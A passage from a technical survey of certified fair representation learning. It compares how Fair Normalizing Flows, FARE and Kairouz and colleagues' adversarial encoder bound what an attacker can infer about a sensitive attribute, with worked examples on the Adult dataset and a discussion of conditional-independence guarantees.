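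The guarantee's weak point is that the designer has to estimate the density of X from real records. By the triangle inequality, the true Δ can exceed the calculated one by up to the sum of the total variation errors in the two estimated densities. Balunović and colleagues admit that these errors are often intractable to compute, so on real data their guarantee applies to the estimated populations. Jovanović and colleagues object that guaranteeing accurate densities requires restrictive assumptions, such as smoothness.

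On the Adult data, the calculated limit on an attacker's balanced accuracy was 61.1%, and a trained attacker reached 59.6%. Task accuracy was 84.4%. The attacker's result is consistent with good density estimates but doesn't prove that they are good, because a better attacker might exceed the limit.

#### A game on a known distribution

Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, remove the predictor from the game and replace the weight γ with a hard constraint. A randomising encoder maximises the loss of the best adversary, subject to

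average distortion between R and X ≤ D.

Staying close to X is meant to keep R useful for tasks that nobody has specified yet. The designer also chooses the adversary's loss, such as log loss or the share of wrong guesses.

They solve the game exactly for one family of populations. Each coordinate i of X is normal with variance σᵢ² and has mean μᵢ in one group and −μᵢ in the other. The coordinates are independent, distortion is squared distance, and the encoder adds independent normal noise. The optimal noise variance for coordinate i is

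max(0, |μᵢ|/√λ − σᵢ²),

where λ is set so that the variances add up to D. More noise goes to coordinates where the groups' means are far apart, and none to those that already vary enough.

For example, suppose two groups of equal size have means of ±1 on one coordinate and ±0.5 on another, and each coordinate has variance 1. Without noise, the best adversary is right 87% of the time. With D = 3, the optimal noise variances are 2.33 and 0.67, which lower its accuracy to 75%. Dividing the noise equally would lower it to 76%.

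Kairouz and colleagues also trained a neural encoder on 20,000 artificial records with 32 coordinates. They tested it against the most accurate possible adversary, which had access to the population distribution and the encoder. The adversary's accuracy was within about 0.7 percentage points of the theoretical optimum. This result covers every attacker because the researchers specified the population themselves.

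Measuring leakage on real data required trained attackers. On the Adult data, the attackers' accuracy at predicting sex fell to about 66%, the share of men, which still allows a large parity gap. The general theorem shows that the representation approaches demographic parity as D grows, because enough noise hides everything, but it gives no numerical limit for a particular D.

### Certificates among people with the same label

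All these limits concern marginal independence in their basic form. The extensions to conditional independence differ:

| Method | Condition for covering every attacker | Conditional independence |
|---|---|---|
| FRG | The trained adversary is optimal | With a separate test for each label |
| FARE | None beyond independent records | With a separate certificate for each label |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | The estimated densities are correct | Only if Δ is calculated within each label |
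| Kairouz and colleagues | The population is known | For one predictor, with an adversary that also sees Y |

Balunović and colleagues say that Δ bounds violations of equalized odds as well as demographic parity. This is wrong if Δ ignores the label, and their own method gives a counterexample on the worked population. For categorical inputs, they prove that the invertible encoder with the smallest Δ ranks the inputs by frequency within each group and gives inputs of equal rank the same code. The most common label is Y = 1 in the group with S = 1 and Y = 0 in the group with S = 0, so the encoder gives these two the same code. In effect, R = Y for people with S = 0, and R is the opposite of Y for people with S = 1.

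Each code is then equally common in both groups, and Δ = 0. But an attacker who knows Y can identify everyone's group by checking whether R matches Y. A classifier that predicts Ŷ = R has a true positive rate of 100% in one group and 0% in the other. Unlike the 70% code, R is also useless for predicting Y without S.

To extend FRG and FARE, the designer runs the whole procedure separately on people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0, allowing each run half of the total chance of error. This requires labels for the test records, and the guarantee applies only to that choice of Y. The two methods' bounds are not directly comparable, because FRG limits the larger of the two gaps and FARE limits their average. A FARE certificate of 10 points would allow a gap of 20 points for one label if the gap for the other were zero.

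Splitting by label also leaves fewer records for each test. The Adult test set has about 5,400 women, of whom only 590 are high earners. For a single fixed attacker, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin for the parity gap of 2.3 points on the full test set and 6.1 points among high earners. In Jovanović and colleagues' experiments on health records, certificates loosened much more at high task accuracy for equalized odds than for equal opportunity, which uses only people with Y = 1.
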